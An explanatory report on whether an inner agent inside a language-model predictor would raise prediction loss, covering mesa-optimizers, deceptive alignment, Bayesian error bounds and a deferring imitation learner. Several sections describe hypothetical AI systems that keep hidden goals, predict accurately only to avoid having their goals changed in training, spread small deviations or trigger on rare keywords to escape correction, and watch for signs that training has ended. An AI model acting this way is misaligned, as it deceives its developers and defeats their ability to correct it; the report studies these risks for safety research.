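# Would an Inner Agent Cost a Predictor Prediction Loss?

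## What it means for a predictor to harbor an agent

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as predictors. A predictor is a model trained only to assign probabilities to the next piece of its data. For a language model, the data are text and the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At this stage the model is called a base model. Companies then train it further as an assistant.

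Researchers in AI safety have long disagreed about whether a predictor could contain an agent with goals of its own. Some argue that such an agent could not survive training, because it would either worsen the predictions by pursuing its goals or take up capacity that better predictions need. Critics reply that an agent might predict well as a means to something else, that an agent may be a simpler solution than it looks, or that training only weakly selects against parts that don't worsen predictions. All of these are claims about how much an agent would increase prediction loss, so it makes sense to start with how training measures that loss.

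### Prediction loss and gradient descent

Give a model the words "She sat down and ordered a" and it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Say it gives "coffee" 0.25. If the text does continue with "coffee", the model incurs a penalty of minus the natural logarithm of 0.25, which is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A probability of 1 would have cost nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The average of these penalties over a text is the prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy:

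$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $q$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next.

Those 1.39 nats need not reflect a mistake. If people in sentences like this one order coffee a quarter of the time, 0.25 is the best probability to assign, and a model that assigned a higher one would lose more on the teas and beers than it gained on the coffees. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero. Any loss that an agent added would be an excess over the lowest loss that a network of the same size can reach.

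A network's outputs depend on its parameters, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) summarize training as taking a body of text, having the model predict the next word at each step, and using gradient descent to reduce the error. The text needs no human labeling because the right answer is the word that follows. Generating text is a separate operation. Software picks a token from the model's distribution, either the most likely one or a random draw, and runs the model again on the lengthened text.

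Gradient descent responds to outputs and has no direct access to the reasons behind them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) builds its analysis on this limitation. Training selects a network for its behavior on the training data, and any objective it might compute with internally affects selection only through that behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point by comparing the network to a person doing a math problem, who doesn't feel like a predictor of anything and just carries the one. Similarly, prediction may have shaped the network without describing what goes on inside it.

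### What counts as an agent

An inner agent is a part of a trained model that chooses among outputs by their expected effect on a goal of its own. The literature also uses the terms mesa-optimizer, daemon and subagent, which are not quite interchangeable. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. When gradient descent, itself an optimizer, produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. They warn that the term refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a subagent inside it.

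If the agent is a separable part of the network, we can ask how much lower the prediction loss would be without it. But if the network makes its predictions through the agent's search, there may be no separate part to remove.

There is also dispute over whether the definition should include search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a forum post, describes a continuum that runs from brute-force search through heuristic search, methods like binary search, direct calculation as in calculus, and decision trees, down to plain lookup tables. A network anywhere on this continuum could steer effectively toward an objective, so according to the post there is little point in worrying about only one end. The post would still exclude totally myopic systems, roughly those that answer the question in front of them and steer toward nothing beyond it. Another test it considers is whether the system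 represents its objective explicitly. Without such a representation, the post argues, one misaligned habit gives little reason to expect another that points the same way. This test seems more useful for the question of prediction loss, because the worry is about a persistent goal, and a network could search very hard for the most likely next word without having any other goal.

### One goal, three places to keep it

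A goal such as getting people to drink more coffee could appear in a predictor in three ways, which people in the debate often conflate.

An agent might act on the goal during training. For example, it might give "coffee" a probability of 0.4 where the evidence supports 0.25. This is a deviation, an output distribution shifted away from the model's best prediction to serve another goal. The shift raises the average loss, and gradient descent pushes against whatever caused it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar regime, in which a network pursues both its own objective and the training objective, and they expect it to be unstable. As the agent grows more competent, it either comes to share the training objective or stops deviating for as long as training lasts.

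An agent can stop deviating from accurate predictions and still keep its goal. It could want people to drink more coffee and still output 0.25 every time, because it expects accurate predictions to preserve it until it can promote coffee freely. Such an agent is an instrumental predictor (called "deceptively aligned" in the literature). Its outputs on the training data may match a plain predictor's token for token.

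The goal might instead belong to somebody in the text. If the passage is a coffee merchant's sales pitch, a good predictor gives "coffee" a much higher probability, because such merchants often say it. The merchant is a simulated character, meaning a person or other agent whose behavior the model predicts because the text requires it. Forum writers also call simulated characters personas, simulacra or masks. A simulated character can lie, plan and pursue its goals over many pages, and predicting this behavior accurately lowers the loss. The argument that an inner agent would increase prediction loss therefore gives no reason to rule out a dangerous character. It applies, if at all, to a goal that the text does not account for.

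The coffee example makes the boundary between a character and an agent behind it look clearer than it is. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans often act as optimizers, so a system that can reason about humans can probably reason about optimization too, and might reuse the same machinery to pursue objectives of its own. They suggest that predicting human behavior could require something similar to human judgment, including internal motives. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so this route to an inner agent starts from abilities that lower prediction loss.

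### What there is to pay for

An agent inside a predictor increases the model's expected loss, measured in nats, each time it shifts a probability away from the best prediction, and only then.

An inner agent could also raise a predictor's loss by taking up parameters, which have to encode a goal, a model of how outputs affect that goal, and a procedure for choosing between outputs. In a network with no spare capacity, those parameters could have stored grammar or geography instead, so the loss is higher than it had to be. In a network with spare capacity, the loss may be unaffected. Some of what an agent needs might even have no effect on the network's outputs on the training data. The loss then has no influence on those parts, though other pressures may, such as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step unless the loss gradient counteracts it.

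An instrumental predictor also has to decide whether to cooperate, so it must work out both what a good prediction would be and whether the moment has come to do something else. Hubinger and colleagues reason that doing both takes more computation than prediction alone, which leaves less for the task when total computation is fixed. They do not say how much less. On a complex task, they write, the extra computation needed to spot opportunities to defect could be small compared with what the task itself requires, and even an inefficient arrangement might persist if no sequence of small improvements leads out of it. Computation is fairly limited in a standard language model, which runs through the same number of layers for each token however hard the token is. How much of that computation goes unused on an ordinary sentence is an empirical question.

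A simulated character needs machinery too, but that machinery is there because it improves predictions. This is why people who believe they are discussing the same thing give such different accounts.

### Where the question came from

Before 2019 writers on the subject mostly spoke of "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the phrase, partly for its anthropomorphic overtones, and their paper supplied much of the vocabulary that later writers use. It dealt largely with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and its authors did not believe that the systems of the day produced dangerous mesa-optimizers. Their reason for expecting optimizers in future systems does carry over to prediction, at least in outline. Suppose a task comes in $N$ instances, each needing its own policy, and that training can spend $P$ bits of optimization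 power, where one bit halves the space of candidate policies. Building a network that can itself perform $x$ bits of search on each instance uses up $f(x)$ of that power. Training has to spread the remainder over all the instances, so the total applied to each one is

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more bit of search inside the network adds a full bit to every instance and takes away only about $f'(x)/N$. If the task is varied enough, building the search into the network works better, and text is among the most varied kinds of data. The paper calls this a toy model, and $x$ is limited because a network can do only so much computation per run. The model also doesn't specify what the search is for, so a search for the most probable next token would satisfy the formula.

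Language models became central to the discussion in 2020, after OpenAI released GPT-3. In a forum thread that year, participants discussed what could go wrong if people gave a much stronger successor, "GPT-N", the opening line of a post on how to audit the cognition of machine learning models and let it write the rest. One participant ran the prompt through GPT-3 and got several vague paragraphs about the definition of artificial intelligence. Another imagined GPT-N starting a post about mesa-optimizers and simulating one partway through, which would in effect be a simulated character. A third imagined a model that had learned the distribution of human writing exactly, except on prompts from people trying to automate AI safety, where some of its continuations would be manipulative.

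In the answer most relevant to prediction loss, the respondent suggested that GPT-N might be running a mesa-optimizer that understood its own situation. They did not think this very likely in the near term, given how GPT-N would be trained. They had no specific goal in mind for such an optimizer and did not think its goal mattered much. Put most simply, they reasoned that language is so hard to master without agent-like processing that a system that masters it has probably developed some. They thought it very unclear how much weight this argument deserved. It still matters here because, if agent-like processing is what makes good prediction possible, a network without it has higher loss, not lower.

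*No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a 2023 forum post replying to tweets by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, states its thesis directly: "Masks (can) have goals. The model predicts next tokens." In its central example, the model knows that it will be shut off forever unless its next token is "no", but the character it is simulating would quote a Rick Astley song, so the model outputs the song. The post limits its claim to models trained offline and as a single unit, where the model's outputs don't affect the text it is trained on next. It largely sets aside later training as an assistant.

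One commenter tried the example on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and got "no" about two thirds of the time. Other commenters suggested that the model had treated the threat as an order to drop the earlier instructions, or that the simulated Rick Astley fan did not want to be shut down either. A hidden agent with an interest in survival would also have said "no", so the answer doesn't show which explanation is right. Both systems were also assistants rather than base models.

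The longest exchange under the post, in which neither side offered measurements, was about whether an agent would be an addition to the predictor at all. The poster argued that training would have removed any separate internal goal that altered the output, and that machinery for deception would be extra machinery with no benefit. Their opponent replied that an agent would not be an addition, because a system that can find the best move in a chess position must be doing something like search, whichever character it is playing. If an actor playing "John" finds the move, the chess skill is the actor's. The opponent also argued that strong planning brings goal-like representations with it, and that the loss does little to determine what those goals are. The poster eventually granted that the machinery that generates the characters could in principle be agentic in its own right, but still thought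 it improbable.

### What would count as an answer

The most direct test would compare the losses, in nats per token, of two networks of the same size trained on the same text, one containing an inner agent and the other the best predictor without one. If the agent's network does worse by more than the random variation between training runs, gradient descent could lower the loss by removing the agent, provided that small changes to the parameters lead from one network toward the other. The agent's network might instead have the lower loss, as the 2020 answer implies, and then training would favor the agent.

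Even when two networks have equal loss, training can favor one over the other. Among models that fit equally well, a learning method with a simplicity bias tends to select those with shorter descriptions, and one with a speed bias tends to select those that need less computation. These biases can favor different models, since a search procedure may be short to describe but slow to run. A bias of this kind could exclude inner agents even if they did not measurably increase the loss, or it could select for them.

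There may also be neither a gap nor a bias strong enough to matter. What the network contains would then depend on its random starting parameters and the order in which it happened to learn things, and a low loss would not be evidence for or against the presence of an agent.

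## What it costs to deviate from the training data

The 2023 post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* builds its case on the fact that an agent inside a predictor can affect the world only through the predictor's outputs. A goal that doesn't belong to the simulated character can influence behavior only by making the model deviate from what the character would have said. The poster wrote in the comments that a separate goal must not cause deviations, "or it would have been squashed in training." Any agency that shows in the text must then come from the people the model is imitating.

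How strongly training suppresses a deviation depends on how much the deviation raises prediction loss. The poster allowed that small or rare deviations might survive, but worried only about the rare ones because a small deviation didn't seem enough for a takeover. The poster did not quantify either kind. The calculations below, up to the Bayesian bound, are original to this report and use only the definition of prediction loss.

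### The price of one deviation

Say three tokens could come next, and the best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent wants the third token, so it outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first token comes next, the model loses ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182 nats, more than it would have. If the third comes next, the model does better by 0.693 nats, because it gave that token twice the probability. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives the expected extra loss:

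$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.109 + 0 - 0.069 = 0.040 \text{ nats}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the output $q$ from the best prediction $p$, written $D(p\,\|\,q)$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so any deviation raises the expected loss.

An agent that did this on one token in 100,000 would add only 0.0000004 nats to the average loss, far too little to see on a loss curve. Training would still push against the deviation, because gradient descent computes a correction at every token and adds the corrections up. The last step of a language model turns a raw score for each token into a probability, and the gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the probability the model gave that token, minus one if that token came next. On average this is the output minus the best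 prediction, which in the example is −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Training therefore pushes the first token's score up and the third's down. The average correction at an affected token is the same size whether the agent deviates everywhere or once in 100,000 tokens, though rarer deviations are corrected less often. If some parameters matter only on the affected tokens, they get no gradient from the other 99,999 to outweigh the correction.

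A single correction is mostly noise, because any of the three tokens can come next even when the prediction is perfect. It takes about 165 affected tokens for the accumulated extra loss to reach twice its standard deviation. If one token in 100,000 is affected, that means about 16.5 million tokens of text, a small fraction of the trillions that large language models train on.

A commenter on the post used a much smaller number to argue that even a tiny prediction error leaves room for a great deal of goal-directed behavior. They imagined a model with a one-in-a-trillion chance, at each token, of outputting a certain keyword. Once the keyword is in its context, the model stops predicting and tries to fill the world with paperclips. The correction here really is tiny. If the keyword never occurs in the training data, the gradient on its score equals its probability, $10^{-12}$, and the extra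 loss is also about $10^{-12}$ nats per token, or 10 nats over ten trillion tokens. What the model would do after the keyword adds no loss, because the keyword never appears in the text the model reads during training.

The commenter's agent, however, would save the keyword for an exceptionally good opportunity rather than produce it at random. Suppose it gives the keyword a probability of 0.01, but only on one token in ten billion. The total added loss over ten trillion tokens is still about 10 nats, but now it falls on a thousand tokens, each with a gradient ten billion times larger than before. Waiting makes the agent easier to correct if such opportunities occur in the training data, but if they don't, training won't correct it.

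The poster doubted that gradient descent would build an inner agent. The extra structure would have to improve predictions as it formed or appear by chance, and neither seemed plausible. The commenter replied that most of the structure would already be there, since a network needs goal-directed machinery to predict goal-directed people. The only new part would be a fault that activated this machinery in the wrong place, and one such activation could arise by chance. Image classifiers have similar faults and misread some slightly altered pictures, called adversarial examples. Whether this matters depends on how often such inputs occur, and the commenter said that rates of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-500}$ would lead to very different conclusions. The poster thought that a character activated by mistake would still be a simulated character.

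They also disagreed about whether training could remove an agent that had already formed. The commenter's extreme case was a network that runs its computation in encrypted form, so that any small change to the parameters turns the computation into nonsense. The poster conceded that an underlying goal might persist in such a network, but not that it would form.

### Small tilts

An agent could also deviate slightly on a great many tokens. Let $u(x)$ be how much the agent wants token $x$, and let it tilt the best prediction toward the tokens it wants:

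$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\varepsilon u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\varepsilon u(x)}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the tilt, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $q$ into the divergence gives an extra loss of

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \ln Z - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{E}_p[u].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\ln Z$ is approximately $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{E}_p[u] + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$. The terms in $\mathrm{E}_p[u]$ cancel, and what remains is

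$$\text{extra loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u).$$

The expected value of $u$ under the tilted output is the derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $\varepsilon$, so the agent gains

$$\mathrm{E}_q[u] - \mathrm{E}_p[u] \approx \varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u).$$

As the tilt shrinks, the agent's gain shrinks in proportion, while the added prediction loss shrinks with the square of the tilt. For example, the agent that wants people to drink more coffee might tilt its prediction in a sentence where "coffee" should have a probability of 0.25. If $u$ is 1 for "coffee" and 0 for everything else, its variance is 0.1875. A tilt of 0.1 raises the probability to about 0.269 and increases the loss by 0.00095 nats. A tilt of 0.01 has about a tenth of the effect on the probability and adds a hundredth as much loss.

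An agent with many chances to act should therefore spread its influence thinly. Raising the probability of "coffee" from 0.25 to 0.40 in one sentence increases prediction loss by 0.050 nats. Raising it by 0.0015 in each of a hundred such sentences produces the same expected number of extra occurrences, but increases the total loss by only 0.0006 nats. Pursuing a goal that many small nudges could serve adds much less loss than pursuing one that depends on a single dramatic output.

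A small tilt raises the expected loss only slightly, but it never lowers it. The slope of the loss with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$, which is zero when there is no tilt and otherwise pushes the tilt back toward zero. This push is weak when the tilt is small. At a tilt of 0.01, it takes roughly 850,000 coffee sentences for the extra loss to reach twice its standard deviation. A small tilt might therefore last a long time, but something other than its effect on the loss would have to produce it, such as chance or a connection to machinery that does improve predictions.

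### Why self-fulfilling predictions don't pay

Some deviations might seem to lower total loss by making later text easier to predict. Suppose the rest of a passage adds 5 nats of loss after "coffee" and 15 after any other drink. A model that made "coffee" more likely could have slightly higher loss on that word but lower loss on the rest of the passage.

This would work if the model were scored on text it had written itself. Such a model could even reach a loss of zero by repeating one word forever. A base model learns from text that people finished writing beforehand. The passage already settles what the woman orders, and the model's probability for "coffee" changes neither that word nor any word after it. In the sum that makes up the prediction loss, each output appears in exactly one term, the one for its own token, so the output that minimizes the total is the best prediction at every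 position. (A network can still do work at one position that helps it predict later tokens, but this gives it no reason to distort the output.)

Late in the thread, the poster granted that the model might contain a planner aimed at predicting tokens rather than at any character's goals, but argued that even this planner would get no reward for manipulating the token stream. The poster called the argument "not airtight" because the planner would sit in a model full of simulated characters who do care about the world, and some of that concern might carry over to the planner. The training text also contains many examples of people saying things to influence what happens next, and a model that learned to imitate them might do the same in its own situation.

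The argument also fails once a model's outputs affect its inputs. The poster's example was a model that can query an external tool during training and use the results to predict better. Part of the network learns to exploit a bug in the tool because this improves predictions. The tool can also reach the web, so the same behavior extends to a much larger set of systems. Training on human ratings creates the same problem, because the model's outputs can influence the rater. Text that a chatbot puts on the internet may also end up in a later model's training data, although no gradient from that training reaches the model that wrote it.

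### A lifetime budget for errors

The added loss discussed so far is per token. A result from the theory of Bayesian prediction, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, limits the total added loss over a text of any length. The predictor in this theory is a Bayes mixture, not a neural network. It has a list of hypotheses, each with a prior weight and a complete rule for assigning probabilities to the next token, and it predicts with the weighted average of those probabilities. After every token, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the token, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

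Suppose one of the hypotheses, $\mu$, is true, and has prior weight $w$. The probability that the mixture $\xi$ assigns to a whole text is a sum with one term per hypothesis, and one of those terms is $w\,\mu(x)$. So $\xi(x)$ is at least $w\,\mu(x)$, a property that *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* calls the most interesting one a mixture has. Taking logarithms gives

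$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side, averaged over texts drawn from $\mu$, is the mixture's total expected excess loss. This step uses the fact that the divergence over a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token, an identity given in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026). The bound, which *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also states, does not depend on the length of the text.

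If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, a true hypothesis 1,000 bits long has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The bound is then 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats, enough for about 17,000 deviations of 0.04 nats. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a version for sequences with no randomness. In that version, the gap between 1 and the probability the mixture gives the correct next symbol, summed over the whole sequence, is at most 693. These are bounds on averages, so the total could be higher for an unlucky text. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a simple argument for a limit 100 times as large that holds with 99% probability, then proves a tighter one.

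The same calculation applies to a single hypothesis that contains an agent. In a Bayesian predictor, each nat of excess loss divides that hypothesis's weight relative to the true hypothesis by about 2.7. If the agent's hypothesis were 100 bits shorter than the true one, it would start with $2^{100}$ times the weight, and about 1,700 deviations of 0.04 nats each would cancel that advantage. An agent that deviates often would therefore soon lose its influence on the predictions.

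An agent that rarely deviates can do better, because the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur or how much harm they do. Assigning a probability of one in a million to a token that was certain to come next adds 13.8 nats of loss, so 693 nats would allow fifty such errors, all of which could come after years of perfect prediction.

The bound also assumes that the text keeps coming from the true distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about this gap in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Any hypothesis can be modified to predict exactly as before until some event happens for the first time, then switch to pursuing a goal. This lengthens its program by roughly the bits needed to describe the goal and the event, plus some overhead. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event occurs,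 so no amount of data before then changes their relative weights. More data helps by ruling out events that have already happened as triggers, but only very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They were concerned with a common way of training assistants, which rewards a model for good answers and penalizes it for straying too far from a base model. The penalty relies on the base model to rule out things the people it imitates would never do. But low prediction loss only makes $D(\text{humans}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small. If humans never take some action and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, the model's loss rises by about a millionth of a nat, while $D(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{humans})$ is infinite. The one-in-a-trillion keyword relies on the same asymmetry, since prediction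 loss heavily penalizes a model for missing things people do but barely penalizes it for leaving a little probability on things they never do. Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open base model. They found that it tended not to rule out simple behaviors and that an agent trained against it exploited this. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic.

### An imitator that asks for help

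Unlike a single network, a Bayesian predictor can detect when its hypotheses disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use this to build a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and defers to the demonstrator when its models disagree. At each step, the learner ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the learner lets the demonstrator choose with the leftover probability.

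Because the imitator takes the minimum probability across the qualifying models, an agent inside one of them can make an action less likely, but can't make it more likely than it would be under the demonstrator, as long as the true model also qualifies. The true model qualifies for the imitator's whole lifetime with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. The paper also proves that requests for help become rare, and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

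In a toy example, the demonstrator picks features of restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the learner starts with about half a million models of how she chooses. At one point the qualifying models assign a particular recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the learner uses the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit.

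In general, the guarantee can require many requests. The bound on their number contains factors of $1/w$ and $1/\alpha^3$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, so the bound in effect grows with the fourth power of $1/w$. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be on the list of models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic.

Cohen announced an early version of the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), and a long argument followed about how often the learner would have to ask for help. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, proposed a hard case with $N$ hypotheses, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis recommends a wrong action and the rest recommend the right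 one. The learner can't tell in advance which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask for help every time. If the correct hypothesis has prior weight $w = 1/N$, the number of questions grows with $1/w$ rather than $\log(1/w)$.

Cohen found this case preposterous for early learning, because most wrong models would fail on even the next paragraph of text, and each observation would eliminate a large share of them. He thought the trouble could only start later, when the remaining rivals could all predict correctly and each was choosing when to err. The number of questions would then depend on the treacherous models' weight relative to the honest one's. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning for AI safety, sketched an algorithm for the deterministic case that needs on the order of $\log(1/m) + m/w$ questions, where $m$ is the total prior weight of the treacherous models.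 While most of the remaining weight is on harmless hypotheses, each question halves the remaining weight. After that, each question removes at least one of the remaining hypotheses, and there can be about $m/w$ of these because none weighs less than $w$.

Christiano accepted the analysis but doubted that $m/w$ was manageable. If models take a trillion bits to describe, he wrote, it wouldn't be surprising for an honest one to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, and a ratio of $2^{100}$ would make the method useless. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter. He added that one question exposes every model that errs when it is asked, and that treacherous models have no individual reason to spread out their errors to exhaust the human. Christiano thought a competent model would avoid erring when many others do, since the learner is most likely to ask then.

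The other dispute was about whether any of this describes neural networks. Evan Hubinger, who led the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that the proposal assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection once he understood that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, not the trained model. He still thought most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent differs from ideal Bayesian learning. Cohen claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning, and agreed with another commenter that a collection of trained networks might all make the same mistake. Cohen has since become more confident about the safety of imitation in general. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival, including the argument from deceptive alignment.

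Hubinger suggested that gradient descent is closer to picking the single most probable hypothesis than to averaging over all of them. Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian prediction well enough to obey some similar bound, though she called proving one for a given algorithm nontrivial. Cohen noted in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that error bounds for the single most probable hypothesis scale with $1/w$, where $w$ is the true hypothesis's prior weight, because each wrong hypothesis can become the most probable and err once before the next replaces it. With a true hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the limit rises from 693 nats under averaging to a number with 302 digits.

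## Agents that predict well for reasons of their own

The main reply to the argument against inner agents is that an instrumental predictor would deliberately predict as well as it can throughout training, because that is the best way to keep its goal until training ends. It would then avoid the penalty for deviating, and its training loss would equal a plain predictor's, so training on that loss would not favor either one.

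Hubinger and colleagues introduced this idea as "deceptive alignment" and illustrated it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. The robot knows it will make five runs, two during training and three afterward. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. For a predictor, going to A means giving every token its best available probability.

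The same paper describes a training environment in which a lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, and always ten seconds later. A system whose goal is to press buttons and a system whose goal is to produce light behave identically there, so any score based on behavior will be the same for both.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, argues that deception is the main way an agent that doesn't care about prediction could do well at it. An agent that cares about prediction could still cause trouble if it cared about long-run accuracy. A commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* imagined one that would accept some bad predictions at first if they helped it seize power and make endless copies of itself, all predicting correctly. The poster thought training would remove any willingness to predict badly. The commenter replied that training would do this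 only if the agent believed during training that bad predictions were worthwhile.

### What the agent has to want and believe

An instrumental predictor, like the grid robot, would need a lot of knowledge for its plan to work. It needs a goal that depends on what happens after the current prediction, or it gains nothing by waiting. It also has to believe it is in training and that its outputs shape its parameters, since otherwise it has no reason to predict well in the meantime. Hubinger and colleagues add that it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. *Scheming AIs* (2023) has a similar list, which includes the belief that doing well in training will give the model, or some other AIs, more power.

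The goal has to reach a long way ahead. In the grid example, the robot values a later visit to B as much as an immediate one. Suppose instead that each run is worth slightly less to it than the run before, by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. If $n$ training runs remain and a very long deployment follows, waiting is better than going to B immediately only if

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon} > 1.$$

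With 1,000 training runs left, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.5%, and with a million left, below about 0.001%. A less patient agent goes to B immediately, and training corrects it.

The example also exaggerates the threat to the agent's goal. One visit to B replaces the robot's goal, whereas gradient descent responds to a single deviation with a small, noisy correction. An agent that understood this would have less reason to fear deviating once, so fear of immediate replacement would not be enough to keep it accurate over trillions of tokens.

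### What next-token training supplies

A forum essay puts the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1%. It argues that pretraining, the next-token stage, gives a model neither the long-term goal nor the awareness of being in training that deceptive alignment requires. Training never rewards a model for giving up accuracy now to gain something later, since its outputs don't affect later scores. A goal only slightly longer-term would compete with the current prediction and still not make waiting worthwhile. The inequality above gives the same result, since a robot with 1,000 runs left still goes straight to B when its $\varepsilon$ falls from 5% to 4%.

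Most internet text also contains no information about the situation of a model that might be processing it. Even if a model could learn about its situation, according to the essay, neither this knowledge nor a long-term goal would contribute to deception without the other. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its effect with the others held fixed, so it would not build either one for its contribution to deception until the other exists.

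But a model might learn about its situation because the knowledge improves its predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* lists several ways this could happen. The knowledge could help a model work out how people selected its training data, or what AI companies will do next. A model might predict text by other AIs by examining its own workings, and the data might include its own earlier outputs. The paper agrees that pretraining gives only a weak incentive to learn any of this, and expects that a predictor could stay unaware of its situation for longer than other kinds of model. But it also expects that learning about the situation will eventually be the most efficient way to improve predictions further. A model could therefore form the required beliefs before it had any goal for them to serve.

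An agent would also need to notice when training had ended, which might be easier. A revised version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that GPT-4 could sometimes tell that an input came from outside its pretraining data, for instance because a person it knew about had since changed jobs. GPT-4 was an assistant, and noticing that a fact is out of date doesn't show that a model believes its outputs shape its parameters. But an agent that already had the other beliefs could use such a fact to decide when to stop waiting.

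One commenter on the forum essay suggested that long-term goals might develop because they lead to good pretraining performance through deception. But deception can lower the loss only to that of a plain predictor. Extending an agent's goal into the future lowers the loss only if a shorter-term goal is already making its predictions worse, and in that case removing the goal would help just as much. The commenter thought the deceptive version might be simpler, which is a separate argument about which model training would produce when losses are equal.

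### An agent that knows only its own computation

Cohen and Hutter doubt that the beliefs would form even in a predictor that knows a lot about the world. They point out that the 2019 paper's examples of deceptive alignment all involve reinforcement learning, although Hubinger holds that its argument covers every kind of machine learning, including imitation, and many others agree with him. An agent inside a predictor has to understand the effects of its actions, but the only effects that have ever mattered are those on the next prediction. It can treat the network as a small environment that takes in information from outside and ends once the prediction is finished. It can explain its experience without assuming that there is a computer on Earth that persists through later updates into deployment.

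They use similar reasoning against an argument they trace to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. In that argument, good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions have to serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the predictor that directs attention would try to take control.

Cohen and Hutter compare two models that the attention-directing part might have of its choices. In Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the computation and the accuracy of the prediction. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, which affects the outside world. Both models fit everything the part has experienced, but Model N is much simpler, so by Occam's razor the part has little reason to take Model M seriously.

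One objection is that Model M should require no additional information, because a network that predicts people well already has a detailed model of Earth, including its computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that to choose between actions, an agent has to know what would happen if it took each of them. Even a perfect model of Earth contains only the action the agent actually takes, so Model M needs additional information to specify which part of the modeled Earth changes with the agent's choice. Cohen and Hutter accept that a computation might affect the world by disturbing the hardware it runs on. But engineers build hardware to prevent this, and an agent using Model N would have no reason to look for the first such effect.

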